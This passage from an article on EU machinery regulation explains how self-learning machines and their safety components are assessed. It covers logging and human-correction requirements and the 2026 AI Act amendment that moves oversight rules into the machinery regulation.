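This gives manufacturers a reason to separate preferences from limits. If a robot arm learns how fast its operator likes to work, and a fixed filter keeps it away from people, the part that evolves does not perform the safety function. The regulation's wording therefore seems to exempt the arm from compulsory third-party assessment, but not if the filter itself keeps learning. The regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving", so there is some doubt about whether the term covers a network that the manufacturer trains once and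 then freezes.

Other requirements apply to the control system as a whole. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Its software-based safety systems must record data on their decisions, and the manufacturer must ensure that these records are kept for one year. Logs of interventions and of new versions of safety software must remain available for five years.

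These rules resemble the division of authority above, but they are stricter about loosening limits. Even an operator with good evidence that a limit is too cautious may not loosen it if that could create a hazard, and has to persuade the manufacturer instead. Under the regulation, a later change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer had not planned it and it adds enough risk to require new protective measures. As with the American plans, a manufacturer therefore benefits from deciding in advance how its machine may change.

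In July 2026, the European Union changed the AI Act so that its requirements for high-risk systems will not apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements, including those on human oversight, to the machinery regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. A manufacturer that sells a self-learning safety component in early 2027 will need a third-party assessment, but may not yet have to meet the AI Act's standards for human oversight.
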